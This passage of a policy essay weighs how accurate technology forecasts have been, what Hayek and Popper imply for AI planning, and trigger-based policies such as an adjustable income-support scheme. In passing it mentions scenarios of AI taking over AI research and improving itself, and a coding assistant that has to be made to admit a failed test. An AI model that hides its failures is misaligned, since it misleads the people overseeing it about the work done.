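| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system existed (partial credit allowed) | 76% |

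The figures are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ so much. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted an average of 2 or better as accurate. Mullins usually allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. Under that rule, a forecast made in 1967 for the year 2000 would have to come true between about 1990 and 2010. An invention that arrived in 1975 would therefore count as a failure and one that arrived in 2008 as a success, while Albright's judges would have decided the opposite in both cases. Under Mullins's rules, 12 of the 32 forecasts she could check from Kahn and Wiener's book succeeded (38%).

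Mullins's margin also makes distant forecasts look better. It allows three years either way for a forecast 10 years ahead but nine for one 30 years ahead. That may be why the success rate was no lower beyond 20 years (36%) than at 10 years (34%), although people presumably know less about more distant dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) applied the same margin to a different set of forecasts and reported success rates of 38% to 39% for those up to 10 years ahead and only 14% for longer ones.

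Kott and Perconti's 76% accuracy is the most encouraging result, and they conclude that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable". Their forecasts came from five sources, including a formal report for defense planners and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether anyone in the world had a system matching each forecast that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. Kott and Perconti suggest in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) that such forecasts can guide NATO's research spending.

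Several features of the study raise the score or make it hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge. They gave partial credit, and they didn't require that any army had widely adopted a system for a prediction to count. The list also contains predictions that nearly contradict each other. One writer expected electromagnetic guns to be unavailable on ground or air vehicles, while another expected one on an aerial gunship. A list made entirely of such pairs would score about 50% whatever happened.

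Kott and Perconti also could not count the technologies that nobody had predicted, so a set of forecasts could score highly on the technologies it listed and still omit the most important one. They call this perhaps their most profound limitation, and consider a missed technology just as serious as a false prediction. For anyone facing radical uncertainty, a missed technology is more serious, because a military planner can at least look into a false prediction.

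The studies agree most closely that information technologies are easier to predict than other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communications were correct, but under half were correct in every other field. Judges gave top marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers pervasively, and some of the lowest to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. In the military study, forecasts about information technologies such as sensors and electronic warfare averaged 0.87 out of 1, while those about physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright argues that forecasters in 1967 could extend existing trends in computing, where power was rising steadily and cost was falling, whereas nothing comparable was under way in hibernation.

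Kay (1998) also discussed Kahn and Wiener in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of change would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Trends are a good guide only while they last, and forecasters in 1966 could not easily have told which ones would continue.

The effects of technologies are harder to predict than the technologies themselves. Wise found that predictions of effects were significantly less accurate, and that experts did little better than anyone else. In Mullins's review, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 18% of economic forecasts. Part of that gap may come from method, since more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises. Those succeeded 30% of the time overall, while forecasts that extended numerical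 trends succeeded 48% of the time. Expert opinion did worst among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 16%. These results support the skepticism of Cochrane and Smith, who are mainly concerned with social and economic effects.

Forecasters also tend to be much too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that their innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they probably expected about that share to come true. They gave odds as high as 5 to 1 in favor, or 83%, for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought those on the main list were likelier than that. But he concedes that the book is ambiguous, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. Without that comparison, we can't tell how hard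 the forecasts were, or whether getting 45% right was a good result.

The records of individual futurists are also disputed. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the foundation that commissioned Mullins's review, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that they had done about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people. A reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. People reached orbit in 1961 and the Moon in 1969. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different set of futurists far more harshly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and finding others too vague to score. The verdict on futurists therefore depends on which ones are counted.

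### The record on AI

In a well-known failed forecast about AI, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used AI widely. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

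Hinton had good reason to expect that AI would get better at reading scans, but he was wrong to infer from this what would happen to the profession. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes faster.

More recently, experts have instead underestimated AI capabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored questions from its 2022 tournament whose outcomes were already known. Forecasting specialists had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts had given it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists, who were less worried about extinction, did worse on AI progress. But across all participants, accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction, so the results do not show whose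 estimate of that risk to trust.

A simple trend line would have done better than these judgments. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 11, 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 174. This was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old rate. The trend's error was modest for a forecast of capability, but the index does not measure effects on employment.

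Forecasts of major milestones have been much less stable. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. At the end of 2025, the group used a new model to forecast full automation of coding about three years later than it had with its old model. Its latest update, in November 2026, reported that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, based on evidence that AI was speeding up research at one laboratory.

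Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, so these revisions do not show that the group reasons badly. They do illustrate the risk of tying a law to a single forecast date. A legislature that based its schedule on the forecast made in late 2025 would, by the group's current estimate, have planned to be ready about three years too late. Anyone who had prepared for a range of dates would have had less to change.

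### From past technologies to AI

Some writers use this history to dismiss present fears. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that breakthroughs from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiment. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) argues that such analogies are empty and that people should instead debate each new idea on its merits. For example, Henry David Thoreau doubted in the 1850s that people in Maine and Texas had anything important to telegraph each other, but we can infer very little about AI from his mistake.

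The famine example also shows that a warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Plant breeders developed higher-yielding wheat and rice in those decades, partly because they feared hunger. The fact that the predicted famine did not come doesn't show that harvests would have kept up without the new varieties.

People also remember technologies selectively. They usually think of inventions that survived, such as printing and aircraft, and forget those that governments eventually withdrew, such as leaded gasoline. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognized the danger. The United States did not finish banning it for cars until 1996. Henderson had foreseen the kind of harm and why it would go unnoticed. Officials had time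 to learn, as Cochrane says they always do, but they took seventy years, during which millions of children absorbed the lead.

Selection effects are most extreme for extinction. Suppose that each of a hundred major inventions had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving all of them, and any historian alive afterwards would have found a record with no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount such a record, but it can't show that the risk was zero.

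A good result on average can also hide a long period of harm. Transformer places the Luddites in what economic historians call Engels' Pause, the decades before the 1840s when British productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. A stocking knitter who was 25 in 1812 would have been over 50 before conditions clearly improved. The people who now judge industrialization a success inherited its gains and did not live through the pause. This doesn't make industrialization a mistake, but "it turned out well" is a poor answer to a worker who asks about the next thirty years. It is also too early for a final judgment on coal, since its effects on the climate are still growing.

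The hardest problem is deciding what to compare AI with. Alexander found that comparing it with major inventions and comparing it with the replacement of one human-like species by another gave opposite estimates of extinction risk. Forecasts about jobs diverge in the same way. If AI is like steam and electricity, people will find new work. Matthew Lowenstein presented a paper at the Hoover Institution that instead compares people under superintelligence to horses. Railroads raised the demand for horses for decades, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. Then trucks and tractors replaced horses in almost all their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

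Lowenstein argues that comparative advantage, the usual economic reassurance, would no more protect people than it protected horses. According to the theory, both sides gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialize. But the theory does not guarantee a living wage. If a tractor can do a day's plowing for $2 and a horse costs $3 a day to feed and stable, the farmer will pay at most $2 for the horse, which does not cover its keep. The comparison has limits, some of which Lowenstein acknowledges. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines, so politics might protect them where the labor market did not.

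Statistics can't settle which comparison is right, but there are better reasons for some than for others. Choosing between the comparisons with steam and with the horse requires an argument about whether there will still be work AI cannot do, as the steam comparison assumes. That argument depends on two forecasts. The first is about AI's capabilities, where extrapolating trends has worked fairly well for a few years ahead. The second is about what people will pay other people to do, which is the kind of forecast Hinton got wrong.

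## Hayek, Popper and the limits of central planning

A government could have excellent forecasts and still lack the knowledge to direct an economy. If its economists knew for certain that AI would halve the labor needed to review contracts by 2030, they still would not know which reviewers could become good negotiators, which clients would pay for more advice, or which firms had a partner willing to try something new. The people involved know some of this already and will discover the rest only when they have to. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can gather such knowledge, a difficulty economists call the knowledge problem. Opponents of a comprehensive plan could use this argument even if premise 1 were false and everyone could foresee the effects of AI.

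### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Hayek joined an argument about socialism that *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarizes. Ludwig von Mises had argued that a country with common ownership of its factories and land would have no market prices for them, and so no rational way to compare production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices by trial and error, revising them whenever a shortage or surplus appeared.

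In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had misunderstood the problem of how best to use society's resources. No single mind ever knows everybody's preferences and all the available resources. Separate people hold pieces of this information, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradictory. If one mind had all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic.

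Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. But he thought they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples of people with such knowledge included a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty, and anyone who knows of an idle machine.

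Official statistics cannot convey this knowledge, because statisticians have to treat different things as alike to count them. Suppose a ministry counts 100 idle trucks and 100 loads to move nationwide. If 60 of the trucks are in the north and 60 of the loads are in the south, local trucks can move only 80 of the loads. The ministry could count by region, but trucks also differ in size and condition, and some will break down tomorrow.

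Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person also needs to know how a decision fits in with everyone else's, and can learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and other users economize without needing to know which of the two happened. Hayek claimed only that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that the result would be perfect.

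Prices work this well only for costs that buyers and sellers have to bear. The price of tin won't include the damage to a river below the mine unless someone makes the owner pay for it. The economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi, whom *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites, therefore treat Hayek's market as an algorithm, not as proof that governments should leave markets alone. How well it performs depends on competition, institutions and the kind of knowledge involved.

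### Predicting patterns but not details

Hayek returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). It blamed the accelerating inflation of the time on policies that most economists had recommended. They had found a correlation between total spending and employment, and concluded that a government could maintain full employment by keeping spending high. Hayek believed that unemployment came mainly from a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries where labor was employed. He thought economists had neglected this cause because nobody could measure it.

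The lecture used a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain why measurement fails. In some complex systems, frequencies can be used instead of facts about each part, as with house fires, which are mostly independent of one another. In an economy, the result also depends on how the parts are connected, so an exact prediction would require information about every part.

We can still make what Hayek called pattern predictions. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game they are watching can say what kinds of moves to expect. To predict the result, they would also need to know the state of every player's attention, lungs and muscles at each moment. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions were still scientific, because events could prove them wrong.

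Hayek himself predicted in the lecture that substantial unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating, though he gave no figure or date. American unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation down. Other theories also predicted that ending inflation would raise unemployment, so this is weak evidence for Hayek's explanation of unemployment. The episode does show that a government can learn something useful from a forecast without details. A similar forecast for AI might be that firms will automate first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch. Premise 1, taken strictly, rules out more than Hayek did.

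Hayek advised policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every detail of their work. Gardeners also pull up weeds, so the comparison is consistent with some intervention.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper, a lifelong friend of Hayek's, developed an argument that concerns the future directly. His target was "historicism", the belief that history obeys laws from which scholars can foretell its course. Marx was his main example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the version in the preface to Popper's 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, which begins with these three steps:

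1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper found step 2 convincing in itself. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would have to know its content, and so would already have made it. He also claimed to have formally proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

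*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to bring mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Another example is Marx, whose own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read them, learn how a revolution might come about and change their practices to prevent it.

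A comprehensive plan for the AI transition faces the same obstacle. AI makes the growth of knowledge even harder to forecast, because AI that does research can change the pace of discovery.

The argument still allows many predictions, as Popper said in the same preface. Economists can predict, for instance, that firms will buy less software if a government taxes it heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he contrasted such conditional predictions with prophecies, which are unconditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of societies.

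Popper objected to mistaking trends for laws, not to using them. A trend lasts as long as the conditions that produced it. Anyone who expects AI benchmark scores to keep rising assumes that companies will keep finding money, chips and new ideas. That assumption may be wrong, but in Mullins's review, forecasts that extended trends were more accurate than expert opinion.

Step 2 is also narrower than it looks, because people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, NASA had not yet chosen a method, but its engineers could judge that they would probably find one. Similarly, someone might correctly forecast that AI will be able to do most office work by a certain date without knowing which algorithm will make this possible. Although Popper's argument rules out knowing the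 content of future discoveries, it allows reasonable estimates of their timing and of the problems they will solve, and a government can do a good deal of planning with such estimates.

### Acting without a master plan

Popper wanted governments to reform society one institution at a time. He called this "piecemeal social engineering", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Reformers would choose a definite problem, such as unemployment or violence, change the institution that deals with it, watch the results and adjust. He favoured this approach partly because, if a government changes ten things at once and wages fall, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

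Popper contrasted this method with "utopian" engineering, which remodels a whole society from a blueprint. He thought utopian planners would meet so many surprises that they would have to improvise anyway, which he called "unplanned planning". They would also need enormous power, and rulers with that much power tend to silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong.

Under a piecemeal approach to AI, a government might lengthen the notice that employers in one industry must give before layoffs, compare hiring there with hiring elsewhere, and then extend or drop the rule. Newsom's order is closer to this than to a blueprint, since it calls for separate studies of severance, insurance and notice periods. Governments would therefore have to do more under Popper's method than under Cochrane's advice to wait for trouble.

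Deciding which reforms count as piecemeal is harder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper, writing in the 1940s, counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though he later firmly opposed Soviet communism. If Popper could misjudge such a large case, people will certainly disagree about whether a new AI agency is a modest reform or the first part of a master plan.

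The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar position by looking at how officials make decisions. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. A fully rational administrator would rank every relevant value, list every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and abolishing all controls, and work out which one served those values best. Lindblom thought this was possible only for very simple problems. Real administrators aim for steady prices and perhaps one or two other things, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expect to revise their choice later.

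This method can overlook important consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* reports Lindblom's answer that every important interest has a watchdog, so bargaining among officials and interest groups may take more values into account than any single planner could. This answer is weak when an interest has no watchdog. A union can defend workers whom an employer wants to dismiss, but the young people whom AI-using firms never hire don't know that they are the ones affected, and they have no organization to represent them.

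Yehezkel Dror, another scholar of policymaking, objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly. An economy that still runs mostly on human labor would meet those conditions much better than one in which AI takes over most work within a few years.

### Applying the argument to AI

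In City Journal, Adam Thierer likens the current debate over AI alignment to the old debate over economic calculation. He argues that alignment is not an equation that anyone can solve, and that it can serve as a pretext for political control of the economy. "Aligned with whose values?" he asks. The proposals that alarm him include the nationalization of leading laboratories, government "kill switches" and a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs.

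Hayek's argument counts against some of these proposals much more than others. In 1945 he described central planning as directing a whole economy by one unified plan. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he had accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition. Officials running a nationalized laboratory would have to decide what it should build and for whom, so they would need the scattered knowledge that Hayek said they could not get. Requiring every developer to test whether its models can break into computer systems takes far less knowledge. Licensing falls between the two, since officials need little knowledge of the economy to check a model against published standards but a great deal to judge whether it is good for society.

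The same distinction counts against governments that pressure individual companies. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026) applies Hayek to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and criticizes the government for pressing a company to reverse its own judgments about safety. But it adds that Hayek's framework is insufficient because advanced AI can concentrate private power, which may justify public rules that apply to everyone.

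Thierer's comparison between alignment and economic planning is also too broad. Getting a coding assistant to admit that its program failed a test is an engineering task. Engineers can define success, run the same system thousands of times and record every number inside it, none of which an economist can do with a market. Engineers still find it hard to interpret those numbers or to foresee how millions of customers will use the system. But the task mostly requires the kind of scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts.

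Thierer's question about values matters more when people want different things from the same system. Hayek wrote that only individuals know how important their ends are to them, so an official standard for how a chatbot should discuss religion would repeat the planners' mistake. However, if the government does not set a standard, a company that serves a single model to hundreds of millions of people has to set one itself.

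Concentration is a problem for Amar Bhidé's argument as well. Bhidé's "massively multiplayer game", with no one in command, describes well how businesses find uses for AI. It doesn't fit the development of the most advanced models, because a handful of companies decide when to train them, which safeguards to add and when to release them. *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé's book building on Knight, also examines how large organizations demand more justification than individual founders do before they commit money to a venture, but those checks protect the organization's investors rather than outsiders.

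Acemoglu raised the same difficulty in a 2023 essay, reprinted in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?* Google and Microsoft, two corporations in the business of centralizing information, were leading the development of AI, and he asked whether anyone should still assume that markets will keep information decentralized. Other companies have since joined or overtaken them, but the leaders are still few. Hayek himself called planning by organized industries a halfway house that few people liked when they saw it. The leading AI companies compete fiercely, so they are not a monopoly. Their competition disperses decisions about products and prices, but it may also push each of them to take greater risks with other people's safety.

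Gregory Dickinson applies the case against central planning to AI law. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed local knowledge that good rules for AI would require, and that agencies update rules so slowly that the law soon falls behind. He thinks existing law already covers fraud and injury, and that courts can extend it one case at a time. His example is a Mississippi law that made social networks verify their users' ages, after which Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state.

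Judges do have an advantage that Hayek would recognize, since they decide with the facts of a particular case in front of them. Relying on judges should work well if a company uses a chatbot to cheat its customers, but less well if a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. A law requiring every such company to carry enough insurance would help, if insurers could price the risk. Dickinson concludes that legal changes should be "rare, modest, and general", which would allow such a law.

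Thierer and other opponents of regulation can reply that modest powers expand. Hayek warned in his Nobel lecture that people who wrongly expect a power to do good tend to give some authority a new means of coercion. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, Congress widened the government's access to business records for terrorism investigations, and the National Security Agency later used that provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. An agency with the power to halt dangerous training runs might use it against a company that had offended the president.

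But government powers do not always grow. Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways in the 1940s, sold them about half a century later and remained a democracy throughout. The risk that these powers will grow is a good reason to write safety laws narrowly, give them expiry dates and let companies appeal to the courts. It is a stronger objection to a kill switch that officials can use at their discretion than to a testing requirement.

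### Could AI do the planning?

Hayek said in 1974 that the real difficulty in planning was finding out the facts, and that computers could easily insert them into the formulas. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI could reduce this difficulty by recording know-how that only local people used to have, and by processing far more information than any headquarters can now. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, is more doubtful about prediction. He argues that AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because adequate data did not exist.

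Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. An AI system that watches a skilled mechanic may learn to diagnose engines, and a planner could then use that skill anywhere. But it can't record what the mechanic would charge for a job that nobody has offered yet. Nor would it stop factory managers from exaggerating their needs to a planner who hands out supplies. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a technology that reorganizes relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies do, and deny that AGI promises a bureaucracy without humans. A planner with powerful AI would also be planning for firms and households that could use their own AI to change their plans faster.

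## Planning without prediction

A government can base a plan on the conditional predictions that Karl Popper accepted, so premise 2, that a plan needs foresight, may be too strong. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organization RAND, gives the containment of Soviet communism as an example (this Popper is Steven, not the philosopher). American officials in the late 1940s expected the Soviet system to collapse eventually if the West stopped it from expanding. They could not say when, but the policy worked after about 40 years. The study credits luck as well as good planning, and anyone who searches history for successful plans will find some. Still, containment shows that a plan can work even if the planners cannot predict when it will succeed.

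### Testing a policy against many futures

Analysts often advise governments by forecasting the most likely future and then finding the policy that suits it best. That policy may fail badly if the forecast is wrong, and the process stalls if the people in charge can't agree on a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed robust decision making for what they call "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The term covers Knightian uncertainty as well as disputes about causes and values.

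The method has four steps:

1. Analysts list the possible policies, the uncertain factors outside the government's control, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. A computer model combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which pairs one policy with one possible future.
3. The analysts search for the futures in which each policy does much worse than the alternatives.
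4. They revise the policies to repair these weaknesses, and test them again.

Planners who work without predictions choose a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures they consider, even if in each future some other policy would do better. In a model of AI and jobs, for instance, they might test policies with the share of work that AI can do in 2035 set anywhere from 10% to 100%, without having to say which figure is likely.

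Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. They tested fixed policies ranging from keeping current policy to a crash effort, and none was robust. Their final policy sets a ten-year environmental target and adjusts the measures every year to reach it, as long as costs stay within a limit. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, compare such a limit to a safety valve. The adjustable policy did well by four different standards for a good future. The team then tested it against surprises, invented by RAND experts, that broke sharply with current trends. It still failed in a few futures, which the team described so that a government could decide whether to accept the risk.

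The study demonstrated a method and made no environmental recommendations. Its main weakness is that a model generates all the futures. Lempert and colleagues hope that a wide enough set will include something close to whatever happens, but a policy that works in a million scenarios can still fail in one the model cannot produce. RAND uses the method for water, energy and coastal planning, where physics and long records limit what a model has to cover, but nobody has comparable records of economies in which machines do most of the work.

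### Fixing the response in advance

A government also has to know when to change course. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) propose that it act now on what is urgent and decide in advance what would make it do more. It chooses facts to track, called signposts, and sets triggers, the values at which it will begin actions it has already specified. Every measure has a "sell-by date", when it will no longer meet the plan's goals. That date comes sooner in some futures than in others, so planners map possible routes, showing where they could switch from one measure to another.

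Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where sea level may rise by 35 to 85 centimeters by 2100 and the population of 16 million may fall to 12 million or grow to 24 million. The plan has to prevent floods for a century, keep water shortages to about one year in ten, and avoid harming nature. They estimated that present arrangements at the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the country's fresh water, would probably last about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add another 10. The government can therefore put off the most expensive works, but it should be careful about choices that rule out others. If it installs huge pumps to keep the lake at its present level as the sea rises, it can no longer store extra water by letting the lake rise too.

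The planners do not need exact dates, and can act on an estimate that a measure will last about 50 years, within a range of 40 to 60. But Haasnoot and colleagues heavily simplified the case and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. They also acknowledge that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works. Planners have decades of warning about changes in the sea, but may have much less about AI.

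### An income-support scheme with triggers

The same approach could work for income support. Suppose a legislature creates a monthly payment for 100 million adults. The payment starts small and rises if employment in the occupations most exposed to AI falls relative to employment in other occupations.

| Relative fall in exposed employment | Monthly payment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | $50 | $60 billion |
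| 5% to just under 10% | $200 | $240 billion |
| 10% to just under 20% | $500 | $600 billion |
| 20% or more | $1,000 | $1.2 trillion |

The legislators have to choose a measure, the thresholds and a payment rule, but they do not need to know whether or when employment will fall, or which inventions will cause it. If employment never falls, the scheme costs $60 billion a year, while a fixed monthly payment of $500 would cost ten times as much. If employment falls by 25%, each adult gets $12,000 a year, compared with $600 under a fixed monthly payment of $50.

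Choosing the measure is hard because different measures can produce very different payments. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied, employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations had fallen only about 2% relative to the whole sample by June 2026, so a payment tied to that figure would have stayed at $50. One tied to the 19% shortfall among young workers would have been $500. The data source also matters, because the Census Bureau's survey showed a much smaller gap than the payroll records.

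The thresholds also magnify errors in the statistics. A fall of 9.9% brings a payment of $200 and a fall of 10.1% brings $500, so a trivial error could cost or save $360 billion a year. The government could avoid this with a sliding scale, paying $50 plus another $50 for every percentage point of the fall. It could also average the figures over several months so that one bad reading would have little effect on the payment.

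A test in the style of robust decision making would find more serious failures. Exposed workers might keep their jobs but accept far lower wages, and then the payment would not rise. A second trigger tied to wages would fix that. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, wage tax revenue would fall just as the cost of the scheme reached $1.2 trillion. The scheme therefore needs revenue that grows in the same futures, such as the automatic profit tax that Smith proposed.

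### Scenarios and resilience for AI

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, suggested a similar policy, small basic incomes that governments could scale up when necessary. He asked policymakers to test their taxes, welfare systems and financial rules against three futures. In the first, AI automates some tasks but workers move to better jobs, as they have in the past. In the second, AI becomes able to do all human work within 20 years, and in the third, within five. Korinek thought each had more than a 10% chance, and wanted experts to revise the odds regularly. He also recommended scenario planning to the US Senate in his testimony, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*.

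In Korinek's model of these futures, wages at first rise in all three because labor is still scarce, then collapse in the two AGI futures as machines become able to do everything. A government that based its triggers only on wages would see wages rising until shortly before the collapse. Korinek therefore recommends tracking AI's benchmark performance, investment in AI, adoption by businesses, productivity and the labor market.

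Three scenarios leave a lot out, though they are easy to discuss. Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of stories about the future is bound to be wrong. Korinek's three differ mainly in how capable AI becomes and how soon, so they would not show, for instance, how a tax system would cope if most of the profits went to companies abroad. The forum post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and combining robust decision making with adaptive pathways. Other work on AI has the same aim but does not use this modeling. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that sound governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national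 AI strategy.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider what to do if their forecast is wrong. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, but admit they cannot be certain. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in itself and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes the kinds of resilience they mean, which include protecting democratic institutions, building the skills that effective defenses require, and taking steps that would help however AI develops. Some of their other measures depend on their own forecast because they assume that people will stay in control of AI.

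Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic restrictions is partly about robustness. They hold that measures designed to contain superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. But a full test of robustness would also examine how well resilience works if AI is not normal. The essay is weaker here, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the possibility of a sudden takeoff and see no need to look beyond the future they describe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and will eventually be able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Secure computer networks and spare hospital capacity would be useful in that future too, but they might be nowhere near enough.

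Governments may not build even this much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss governments' reluctance to pay for resilience. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers an economic explanation for underinvestment: everyone shares the benefits, while the burden falls on the few who must slow down or keep spare capacity.

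### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies already use their own triggers. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the gain, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself.

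By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. The policy allows for this delay, because the threshold applies should the company "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

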